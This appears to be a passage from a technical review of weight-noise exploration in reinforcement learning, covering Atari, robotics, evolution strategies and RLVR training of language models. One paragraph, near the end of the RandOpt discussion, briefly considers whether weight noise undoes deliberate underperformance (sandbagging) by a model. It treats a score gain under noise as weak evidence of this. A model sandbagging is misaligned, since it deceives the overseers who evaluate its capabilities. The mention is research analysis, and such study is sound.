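The gains are sizeable and cover most of the games. But each score is the highest the agent reached during training, which favours any method whose scores fluctuate. In Asteroids, NoisyNet raised Dueling's score from 2,220 to 86,700, with a spread of about 80,000 between seeds. Scores in Montezuma's Revenge again stayed close to zero, with the best NoisyNet agent reaching 57, compared with 4,753 for the human player.

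These results are weaker evidence than they seem for the idea behind Fortunato and colleagues' method, that one change to the weights can alter behaviour consistently over many steps. Their agents draw new noise after every training update. The two DQN variants update after every action, so their noise lasts for just one action, while in A3C it lasts for a short run of steps between updates. A DQN agent with NoisyNet can therefore choose differently each time it returns to a state, much as it would with action noise. This may help explain why NoisyNet did poorly in long corridors in the 2023 test.

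The two methods also helped in different sets of games. Of the 8 games in which Plappert and colleagues' weight noise finished ahead of epsilon-greedy, NoisyNet improved DQN in 5, made almost no difference in Alien and lowered the score in Frostbite and Seaquest. Of the 11 in which their weight noise finished behind, NoisyNet improved 10 and tied in the other. The training lengths and scoring methods differed, so a perfect match was unlikely. But if both methods worked by making exploration more consistent, they would probably have helped in roughly the same games.

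Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that weight noise also changes the loss that training minimises, and that it may help simply by making the network easier to train. They leave separating this effect from exploration to later work. This explanation applies less to Plappert and colleagues' off-policy method, which trains the noise-free network and adds noise only to collect data.

### Later results with robots

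The scores from 2017 are now mainly of historical interest, since researchers have replaced DDPG with stronger algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC). But researchers still claim that weight noise explores better than action noise. A comparison from 2020 shows that Venkatkrishna and colleagues overstated this in 2026, when they wrote that noise held for a whole rollout has "consistently matched or outperformed" action noise in continuous control.

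That comparison comes from *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, in which Raffin, Kober and Stulp introduce generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE). gSDE follows the 2008 method of Rückstieß and colleagues, but computes the offset from the inputs to the network's last layer instead of from the state, which amounts to weight noise in that layer alone. It also draws new noise every n steps. With n = 1, the noise changes at every step, as in ordinary action noise, and with n equal to the length of the rollout, it stays fixed throughout.

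Raffin and colleagues tested several kinds of noise with SAC on four simulated walking robots, in 10 runs of a million steps each. The table gives the average scores.

| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,562 | 2,600 | 1,661 | 2,216 |
| Independent action noise | 2,994 | 3,394 | 2,434 | 2,225 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise | 2,692 | 2,849 | 2,200 | 2,089 |
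| Weight noise, as in Plappert and colleagues | 2,834 | 3,294 | 1,685 | 2,294 |
| gSDE, new noise every 8 steps | 2,850 | 3,459 | 2,646 | 2,341 |
| gSDE, new noise every rollout | 2,741 | 3,044 | 2,503 | 2,267 |

Weight noise scored lower than independent action noise on three of the four robots, and on Hopper it was hardly better than no noise. Its 2017 advantage on HalfCheetah had also disappeared, although the simulator and the learning algorithm were both different. Weight noise beat drifting noise on three robots. Raffin and colleagues used only one size of weight noise, 0.2, and another value might have worked better on Hopper.

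The two gSDE rows differ in how long the noise lasts. On all four robots, drawing new noise every 8 steps gave a higher average than keeping the same noise for the whole rollout, though some of the gaps are within the margin of error. Raffin and colleagues argue that an agent with fixed noise explores too little in a long rollout because it tests only one variation of its policy.

They avoided independent noise mainly because, when they tried it on a real robot neck moved by tendons, the rapid jerks were damaging the tendons and they had to stop. Two hours of training with gSDE on the same robot produced a controller about as accurate as one that engineers had designed by hand. Weight noise also gives smoother movements. On the four simulated robots, movements during training were 41% to 61% as jerky with weight noise as with independent noise. For physical machines, this smoothness may be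 a better reason to use weight noise than the scores.

Weight noise's sensitivity to its scale remains a problem. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) compares the two kinds of noise on problems in which a controller steers a very large population of interacting agents. They performed about equally well on standard problems, but only when the weight noise was carefully tuned. Learning was slower with action noise on some problems where the outcome also depends on how the whole population is acting. The adaptive rule from 2017 was meant to remove the need for tuning, and some researchers still use it. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) applies this adaptive weight noise to both networks that steer a robot through a maze.

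The rule sets only the size of the noise, and the direction is random. Karino, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise*, argue that this is inefficient in a network with very many weights, where most directions may be useless. They make the noise favour directions that earned high rewards in recent rollouts. This works poorly when there have been no rewards yet, as they showed on a toy problem with two weights and a reward only near the solution. Purely directional noise reached the solution in 44 of 100 runs. Equal noise in all directions reached it in all 100, but took about 4,600 steps on average. They then combined the two, using equal noise when recent rewards were all alike and directional noise when they differed, and solved all 100 in about 1,250 steps. On simulated robots, the combination was competitive with earlier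 weight noise on ordinary tasks and better when rewards were sparse.

### Coloured action noise

If weight noise helps mainly because it persists, action noise with the right amount of persistence should bring much of the same benefit. Researchers describe this persistence as the colour of the noise. Noise of colour β has power proportional to 1/f^β at frequency f, so it varies more slowly and smoothly as β increases. White noise (β = 0) is independent at every step, red noise (β = 2) drifts much as Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise does, and pink noise (β = 1) is halfway between.

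Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, compared these types of noise using SAC and another off-policy algorithm, MPO. Pink noise did significantly better than white noise and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise over a wide range of tasks, and they recommend it as the default for continuous control. This fits the suspicion that the drifting noise used in the 2017 tests was a weak baseline because it changed too slowly. *Colored Noise in PPO* reports that correlated noise also does better than white noise in on-policy learning.

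*Pink Noise LQR* shows mathematically, for a simplified linear control problem, that the colour of the noise affects both the expected cost and which policy is best. As with NoisyNet, some of the colour's effect on training may therefore have nothing to do with finding new behaviour. The best colour also varies with the task, according to *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026), which models its noise on how babies' movements change as they develop.

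In the largest recent comparison, *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) are more sceptical about final performance. They trained SAC on four simulated tasks with sparse rewards: reaching with a robot arm, pushing a block, picking up and placing a block, and turning a block in a robot hand. They tested 49 combinations of starting and final noise colour, plus gSDE with new noise every rollout, using 30 seeds per task for a total of 6,000 runs.

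Before any training, the colour of the noise strongly affected how far the arm moved. In 50 steps driven by noise alone, the gripper got an average of 24.5 cm from its starting point with white noise, 47 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. The effect on learning was much smaller. Pink and red noise sped up learning on average, but most of the gain came from the reaching task, and on the pick-and-place task 15 of the 48 coloured schedules learned more slowly than white noise. López and Cruz suggest that persistent noise may keep the gripper open or closed for too long for the robot to discover a grasp. No strategy ended with a significantly higher success rate than white noise. López and Cruz still recommend red noise, because it learned about as fast as pink and made the movements much smoother.

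gSDE was the worst of the 50 strategies both in speed of learning and in final success. Since it drew new noise once per rollout, it was also the closest thing in the study to Plappert and colleagues' method. There are two reasons not to read too much into this. López and Cruz chose some of the training settings from pilot runs with white noise, which may have put gSDE at a disadvantage. They also used hindsight experience replay, a technique that relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever it happened to achieve. A block pushed to the wrong place then counts as a successful push to that place, so the agent gets useful rewards long before it reaches the real goal. In the sparse tasks of 2017 the agent had no such help, and those were the tasks on which weight noise had its clearest successes.

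## Evolution strategies, from Atari to language models

The methods described so far use noise to produce experience, and backpropagation to compute how each weight should change to make good actions more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) learn from the weight noise itself, without backpropagation. The program makes several copies of the policy, adds different random numbers to the weights of each copy, runs each one for a whole rollout and records only its total score. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly. The idea dates from the 1970s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues scaled it up to deep networks that play Atari games in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

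### One update by hand

Let F(θ) be the total reward of a rollout with weights θ. ES maximises the average of F over a cloud of nearby weights, θ + σε with ε ~ N(0, I). The slope of this average is

∇_θ E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε].

The right-hand side contains no derivative of F, so the program can estimate it by trying n random perturbations and averaging. The update is then

θ_new = θ + (α/(nσ)) Σ_i F_i ε_i,

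where F_i is the score of copy i and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Here is one update with invented numbers. The policy's two weights are currently (1.0, 0.5), with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. The four perturbations come in opposite pairs, which Salimans and colleagues used to make the estimate less noisy.

| ε | Weights tried | Score F | F · ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.10, 0.55) | 12 | (12, 6) |
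| (−1, −0.5) | (0.90, 0.45) | 8 | (−8, −4) |
| (0.5, −1) | (1.05, 0.40) | 9 | (4.5, −9) |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.95, 0.60) | 11 | (−5.5, 11) |

The last column adds up to (3, 4). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives an estimated slope of (7.5, 10), and multiplying by α gives a step of (0.075, 0.1), so the new weights are (1.075, 0.6). The two better copies both had a larger second weight, so that weight rises more. One of them had a larger first weight and the other a smaller one, but the copy with the larger first weight beat its opposite by more, so the first weight also rises.

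The copies can run on separate computers. Each computer can regenerate the others' noise from their random seeds, so they only have to exchange scores. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes. The same task took about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

### Long rollouts and many weights

Salimans and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer weight noise in long rollouts. A policy gradient, the usual estimate based on action noise, multiplies the total reward R by a sum with one term for each of the T steps. If no single action has much influence on the reward, the variances of the two estimates are roughly

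Var[policy gradient] ≈ Var[R] · Var[Σ_t ∇_θ ln π(a_t | s_t; θ)],

Var[ES] ≈ Var[R] · Var[ε/σ].

The variance of the policy gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, T, because the terms of its sum are uncorrelated. The variance of the ES estimate does not depend on T, because ES draws its noise only once per rollout. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 would therefore require about 100 times as many rollouts to estimate the policy gradient with the same precision, but no additional rollouts for ES.

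This assumes that both kinds of noise make the total reward vary by a similar amount. Policy-gradient methods can also reduce the problem by discounting later rewards or learning to predict them, though both can bias the estimate. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend ES for tasks where rollouts are long, actions have lasting effects and good predictions of reward are unavailable. In a test on the game Pong, they varied the number of frames between decisions from one to four, and ES learned about equally fast each time. That fits the argument, but they tested only one game and did not run a policy-gradient method for comparison.

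The weakness of ES is that, in the general theory, the number of updates it needs grows in proportion to the number of weights. Each rollout gives only one number about a change to all the weights at once. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. For example, feeding a linear model two copies of every input doubles its weights without making the problem harder, provided you scale down the noise and the learning rate to match. On Atari, they got slightly better results with a larger network than with a smaller one.

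### Twenty-five times more frames

Salimans and colleagues trained ES on 51 Atari games for a billion frames each. ES scored higher than the published A3C results on 23 games and lower on 28. A3C had used only 320 million frames, but the two methods needed about the same amount of computation because ES skips backpropagation.

Plappert and colleagues compared these ES scores with those of their DQN with weight noise, which had trained on 40 million frames per game. DQN did better on 15 of the 21 games they tested, with 1/25 as much data. Both methods explore by changing the weights, so most of the difference probably comes from how they learn. ES learns only from a game's final score, while DQN learns from every step and can reuse old ones. DQN's advantage in computation is smaller than its advantage in data because it does more work per frame. The result is still a good reason to combine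 weight noise with gradient training wherever gradients are available.

### Thirty perturbations for billions of weights

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied ES to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The earlier results had made ES look like a poor choice for language models, which have a thousand times more weights than an Atari network. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more perturbations per update for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 per update, with σ = 0.001, and made 500 updates. Each perturbed copy generated its top-rated token at every step, so all the variation in the answers came from the weights.

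The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers using arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 questions and tested on 2,000 others. They compared ES with two standard methods that explore by sampling tokens. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model answer each question several times and makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the reward. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. GRPO used 30 answers per question.

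| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods used the same number of training answers. The smallest model almost never answered correctly at first, so PPO and GRPO had hardly any good answers to reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES improved the model anyway because changing the weights can create a better model to continue from.

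It is still surprising that 30 perturbations were enough. If the score changes linearly near the current weights, the cosine of the angle between the estimated slope and the true one is about √(n/(n + d)), for n perturbations and d weights. A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1. With n = 30 and d = 1.5 billion, the cosine is about 0.00014, so the step is almost entirely random.

A random step does little harm if the score is insensitive to most directions. If only 100 independent directions affect the score, the same formula gives a cosine of about 0.48 within those directions, which is good enough for steady progress, and the rest of the step has no effect. Some evidence suggests that language models are like this. Earlier research found that further training often works even when it can change the weights only within a small random subspace, and Qiu and colleagues offer this as a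 possible explanation. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also cites Liang and colleagues, who found that the curvature of the training landscape is concentrated in a few directions.

### A stronger baseline, and forgetting

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using Qiu and colleagues' ES code and a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe ES as within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO. This is true except for Llama 3.2 1B on Countdown, where ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%.

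For that model, the ES score is close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues found, but the GRPO score is almost three times theirs. On Qwen2.5 1.5B the gap is even larger, with 56.4% for GRPO compared with 14.8% in the earlier study. Abdi and colleagues report the highest accuracy during training, which raises both methods' scores a little but can't explain a difference of this size. Much of the advantage of ES in 2025 probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. It is now fairly well established that ES can work with 30 perturbations.

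Abdi and colleagues then used HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense about how a described scene continues, to check what the 1.5B Qwen model lost while it learned Countdown. The score stayed stable with GRPO, but with ES it fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after Countdown performance had levelled off at around 200 updates. After 500 updates, the total change to the weights was about 1,000 times larger with ES than with GRPO. GRPO had left around 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while ES had changed nearly all of them.

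The calculation above predicts this. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, each update moves a typical weight by about 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009, in a nearly random direction. Over 500 updates, these steps add up to about 0.00009 × √500, or 0.002. This movement may not matter for Countdown, but some of it can damage abilities the training score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, for instance by shrinking the weight changes, and they measured forgetting with one model and one older task.

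In an earlier, more reassuring result, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7B model to give short answers and found that ES changed its output probabilities less than GRPO did for a similar reward. They took this as a sign that the model kept its existing abilities. But they measured the change on eight simple questions, such as the capital of France, so they could easily have missed losses elsewhere.

### Guessing near the trained weights

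If 500 updates mostly shift each weight at random by about 0.002, a single random jump of that size might sometimes be enough. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that it often is. Their method, RandOpt, makes no updates. It draws 5,000 random perturbations, with σ equal to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, tests each perturbed model on 200 training questions, and keeps the 50 models with the best scores. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer.

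Gan and Isola tested this on six models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry. Every method had the same training budget. The table shows some of the results on test questions, in percent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Columns labeled "Vote" use a majority vote over 50 answers, and the others use a single answer.

| Model and task | Original | Original, vote | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, vote | ES, vote |
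|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chemistry | 38.5 | 43.2 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |

RandOpt uses a vote, so the fair comparisons are with other methods that use one. It beat a vote over the original model in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and task, so voting alone does not explain its gains. It lost to ES with a vote in 26 of the 42. In a longer comparison on Countdown with the OLMo model, voting raised PPO, GRPO and ES to about 79%, which removes more than half of RandOpt's lead. Gan and Isola use random guessing as evidence that good solutions are common around the weights of a large trained model, and do not claim that it is the best way to train.

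Helpful perturbations are more common in larger models. With σ = 0.005, none of the 500 perturbations tested on the 0.5B Qwen model matched or exceeded its original GSM8K score, while 64% did on the 32B model. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%. These figures include ties, and if noise only changed a few answers at random, about half the perturbed models would match or exceed the original. Gains of at least five percentage points also became more common as the models grew, which is stronger evidence. RandOpt failed completely on a model with 0.1 billion weights and on networks with no previous training.

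Perturbations that helped with one task often hurt another, so most of them produced specialists. Gan and Isola reproduced something similar in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When they trained the network on a mixture of curves, such as waves and straight lines, some of 1,000 randomly perturbed copies continued a given line much better than the original did. None did when the network was untrained. A network trained only on lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so noise could not improve it. These results suggest that varied training leaves many specialised behaviours close to the final weights.

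### Formatting, luck and voting

Some of the gains on GSM8K came from putting answers in the right format. The prompt asked for the final answer after a marker, and a model that left out the marker scored zero even if its answer was right. Gan and Isola broke down the 3B Qwen model's results under a strict checker. RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points from correct answers that the original model had put in the wrong format and 12.3 points from questions the original had got wrong, and lost 0.7 points on questions the original had got right. Part of the 12.3 points may come from the vote. The table's score of 79.8% for the original model is much higher than this breakdown implies, so the main test evidently used a more lenient checker.

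It is less clear whether the perturbed models can solve problems that the original would never solve. The natural check is to draw 50 answers from the original model and count a question as solved if any of them is right. Gan and Isola label one of their baselines as this check, but on Countdown the 1.5B Qwen model scores 19.5% on it, compared with 30.8% for a majority vote. A majority vote can't be right unless at least one answer is right, so this baseline must measure something else.

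Selection is another problem, because the model that scores best out of many random ones is partly lucky. If 5,000 models all had a true accuracy of 60%, their scores on 200 questions would vary with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the best would score about 13 points too high. The real effect is smaller, since perturbed models give many of the same answers, but the training scores still can't be trusted. Gan and Isola avoided this problem by reporting results only on separate test questions, where the gains from having the 50 models vote together held up.

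Individual perturbations are less reliable. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a smaller search, which tested 300 perturbations per model, kept the best 20 and retested them on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still helped in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of them did. A larger search might find better perturbations, but more would also score well by chance and need to be excluded.

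Gan and Isola considered whether the noise was undoing deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). They think it was not, because RandOpt also improved the OLMo 3 7B base model, whose training data and methods are public. A higher score under weight noise is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging on its own.

Changing the weights may not even be necessary. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added a random bias to the model's token scores without changing the weights. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as adding noise to all the weights. They also show mathematically that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the token scores, and they attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting.

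Like weight noise, such a bias can change which token ranks first. But a bias that stays the same throughout an answer favours the same tokens in every context, much like the single coin flip in the corridor. For these tasks, keeping the noise persistent and choosing well among the draws may matter more than whether the noise is in the weights.

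## Weight noise in training language models to reason

Evolution strategies and RandOpt don't use gradients. The usual way to train a language model to reason does, and it relies on token sampling to vary the model's outputs. In 2025 and 2026, three teams added weight noise to this kind of training, much as Plappert and colleagues had done with Atari games.

### What a group of answers teaches

In RLVR, the reward is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO compares each reward with the average of the group of answers to the same question:

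A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

The advantage A_i determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer i's tokens. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

If all 8 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Venkatkrishna and colleagues call this a zero-advantage group. When the model solves a question 1% of the time, all 8 answers are wrong in 92% of groups, so progress is slowest on the questions where the model has the most to learn. The model also learns nothing from groups in which every answer is right.

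The other problem is that training may only make known solutions more frequent. Bai and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yue and colleagues, who found that RLVR mostly reweights solutions the original model could already produce. The usual way to check this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

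pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Bai and colleagues use n = 300 and k up to 256. A problem that the model solves once in 300 attempts scores 0.3% at pass@1 and 85% at pass@256. Training that only reweights known solutions would therefore raise pass@1 a lot and pass@256 very little.

### How small errors add up

A higher temperature makes each token slightly more likely to be a bad one. This increase in the error rate would be hard to notice in a single sentence, but it can ruin almost every long answer. Suppose each token has a 0.01% chance of derailing the argument, and the model never recovers. An answer of 5,000 tokens then has a 61% chance of avoiding such an error. If the chance per token rises to 0.1%, that probability falls to 0.999^5000, or 0.7%.

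Bai and colleagues prefer weight noise mainly because, in the ideal case, it risks damaging the model's reasoning once per draw instead of once per token. If 30% of draws ruined the model and the others left its error rate unchanged, 70% of the perturbed models would reason as well as before, no matter how long the answer was.

The real contrast is probably smaller. Models can notice and correct a slip, so a bad token does not always ruin the answer. Weight noise can also raise the error rate slightly at every token, and this damage grows with length too. *QaRL* (2026) describes this in models that generate answers at low numerical precision, where rounding errors built up over long answers and led to repetitive, garbled text. The original token noise also remains, usually at a temperature of 1.

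### PSN-RLVR

Bai and colleagues call their method PSN-RLVR, for parameter-space noise. They draw new noise at each training step and by default add it only to the MLP layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. The noisy model generates 8 answers to each of 512 questions, and they use these answers to update the clean weights. All 4,096 answers come from the same noisy model, so the 8 answers to each question still differ only through token sampling.

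The clean model would have chosen the same tokens at different rates, which biases the update. Bai and colleagues correct for this with truncated importance sampling. They multiply each token's contribution by

w = min(π_θ(a)/π_θ'(a), C), with C = 10,

where π_θ is the clean model and π_θ' the noisy one. Take the two-token example from the first section, where noise raised the probability of token B from 27% to 57%. Each B the noisy model writes gets a weight of 0.47, and each A gets 1.7, which restores the proportions of the clean model. The limit C is there for rare tokens. If the clean model would choose a token 5% of the time and the noisy one only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 50, and a single such token could dominate the update. Cutting it to 10 brings back a little bias but makes training steadier.

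This correction also slows down learning from good tokens that the noise makes more likely. If noise makes a good token 100 times more likely, that token gets a weight of only 0.01. The clean model can still learn from it, but much more slowly than from a token it was already likely to produce.

Bai and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting σ. The first is the adaptive rule from 2017, which uses the previous batch to keep the noisy model at a set distance from the clean one. In the second, the clean model first writes two trial answers to each question. If the answers are more alike than in earlier batches and the model is also more confident in them, σ rises by 1%. Otherwise it falls by 1%. σ always stays within 20% of its starting value. Writing the trial answers slowed training by about 8%.

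The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five sets of mathematics problems: the American competition papers AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, plus OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Training | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7 | 48.7 | 74.7 |
| With fixed weight noise, σ = 0.004 | 43.6 | 50.0 | 77.1 |
| With the 2017 rule | 42.5 | 48.7 | 75.1 |
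| With trial answers | 44.1 | 50.6 | 79.5 |

The gains are largest at k = 256. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, fixed noise lowered pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9% and raised pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5%. A later abstract by Bai and colleagues also reports tests on Llama-3.1 and in science and coding, but gives no figures for them.

Higher scores at large k and lower ones at small k could arise simply because noise slows training. GRPO makes a model's answers less varied, so a model that trained more slowly would keep more of its original variety and be right less often on the first attempt. A GRPO run that stopped earlier would be a good control, but Bai and colleagues don't report one. Slower training does not easily explain the results of the version with trial answers, which improved the average at every k in the table.

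The smaller experiments mostly vary where the noise is added and how large it is. Noise in the MLP layers gave better results at large k than noise in all layers or only in the final layer. With σ = 0.006, average pass@256 was higher than with 0.004 or 0.005, but pass@1 was lower. Truncated importance sampling raised pass@256 from 74.3% to 76.9%. Without it, weight noise did slightly worse than GRPO's 74.7%, although Bai and colleagues describe the uncorrected version as better than GRPO at large k. Adding weight noise to a training method that rewards pass@k directly raised its pass@256 from 76.4% to 79.1%.

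### Weight noise against temperature

To compare weight noise with token noise, Bai and colleagues trained with GRPO at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.7. Performance fell above 1.5. They also tried different temperatures at test time. The table shows pass@256 for weight noise with σ = 0.004, for the best training temperature, and for the best test-time temperature.

| Test | Average answer, tokens | Weight noise | Best training temperature | Best test temperature |
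|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 738 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 923 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1,030 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 1,978 | 81.6 | 72.7 | 71.7 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that weight noise helps more as answers get longer, but the evidence comes almost entirely from AIME 2024. AMC 2023 had no room for improvement, and the gain on AIME 2025 was smaller than on OlympiadBench, even though AIME 2025 has longer answers. Answers also average far fewer than 5,000 tokens, so the test does not cover the lengths where the argument is strongest.

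The AIME 2024 result is fragile as well. The exam has only 30 problems, so one right answer to a problem the model otherwise never solves adds 2.8 points to pass@256. Three such answers out of 9,000 would add 8.5 points, nearly the whole lead over the best training temperature. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A method that makes wrong answers more varied can therefore raise pass@256 without improving the model's reasoning.

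Bai and colleagues report two different AIME 2024 scores for fixed noise with σ = 0.004, 81.6% and, in the comparison of noise schedules, 74.6%. Using the lower score shrinks fixed noise's lead over the best training temperature from 8.9 points to 1.9. If the higher score is used instead, the average benefit of the trial answers over fixed noise across the five tests shrinks from 2.4 points to about 1. They don't explain the discrepancy or report how much scores vary between training runs.

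They also looked for new kinds of solutions, using Google's Gemini model to help examine AIME 2024 problems that the original model got wrong in all 300 attempts and the noise-trained model got right at least once. They concluded that the successful answers used approaches missing from the original model's attempts. But a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

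The example they print doesn't support the claim. Each corner of a regular octagon is red or blue at random, and the problem asks for the probability that some rotation puts every blue corner where a red one was. The solution credited to the noise-trained model reaches the right answer, 115/256, with the wrong counts. It counts 9 suitable colourings with at most one blue corner, 20 with two, 40 with three and 46 with four. The true counts are 9, 28, 56 and 22, which also add up to 115. For example, the solution rejects two neighbouring blue corners, although a quarter turn moves both onto red ones. The mistakes may have come from the summary rather than the model's own answer, but a program that checks only the final number would have rewarded this solution.

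### 3PO and learned noise

Venkatkrishna and colleagues call their methods Perturbed Parameter Policy Optimization, or 3PO. An optimiser named IVON replaces the usual one and learns a bell curve for each weight instead of a single value. Together, these curves are an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over plausible weights. To perturb the model, the program draws

θ' = m + σ ⊙ z, with z ~ N(0, I) and σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

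Here m is the mean of each weight, h estimates how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes, δ is a small constant, and λ sets the overall amount of noise. Weights with larger h get less noise, whereas Bai and colleagues use the same σ for every weight they perturb.

The three variants all use 16 answers per question:

- B3PO draws one set of weights per training step, which writes all 16 answers. This is the closest to PSN-RLVR.
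- M3PO draws four sets, and each writes 4 answers. It computes advantages within each group of 4 and averages the four updates.
- C3PO also has four sets write 4 answers each, but computes advantages over all 16 together.

Pooling matters when the draws differ in what they can solve. Suppose one draw gets a question right in all 4 attempts and the other three draws never do. M3PO groups the answers by draw, so all the answers in a group get the same reward and every advantage is zero. C3PO pools the 16 answers, 4 of which are right, so the model learns from all 16.

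C3PO also has to correct a mismatch, because its answers come from four models and the update uses a fifth draw. It computes the ratio between the probabilities that the generating model and the model being updated give to the whole answer, and discards the answer if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. Without a correction, training made no progress. These limits are strict for long answers, since an average difference of 0.07% per token in the same direction doubles the ratio over 1,000 tokens. C3PO therefore cannot learn from an answer that is ten times more likely under one draw than under the model being updated, although such answers are an important reason for exploring with weight noise.

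Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 2 million worked examples, then used RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared 3PO with GRPO and three token-level methods. EntReg rewards variety in token choice, Polaris raises the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 when variety drops, and KL-Cov restrains tokens whose probability and advantage rise together. The table shows average pass@1 on six tests.

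| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 35.0 | 32.7 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 45.4 |
| EntReg | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| Polaris | 41.5 | 45.8 |
| KL-Cov | 42.3 | 45.1 |
| B3PO | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| M3PO | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| C3PO | 44.0 | 46.9 |

C3PO scored 1.0 and 1.5 points higher than GRPO, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 on each score. Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the Olmo comparison with three seeds, and C3PO scored higher each time, by an average of 0.9 points (p = 0.027). This is better evidence than a single run, but three seeds are still few. B3PO did slightly worse than GRPO on Olmo. Venkatkrishna and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that their approaches "consistently improve" on GRPO. They changed this to "can improve" in the revised abstract, which fits the table better.

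They say the gains are concentrated on the harder AIME problems. The largest gain is 5.8 points, for C3PO with Qwen on AIME 2026. With 8 answers to each of the 30 problems, that is 63 correct answers out of 240 instead of 49.

C3PO also outperformed GRPO in code generation. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the model scored 9.5% before RLVR, 13.8% after training with GRPO, and 15.2% after training with C3PO. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that exploration helps more when the model starts out weak.

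### Counting the rescued groups

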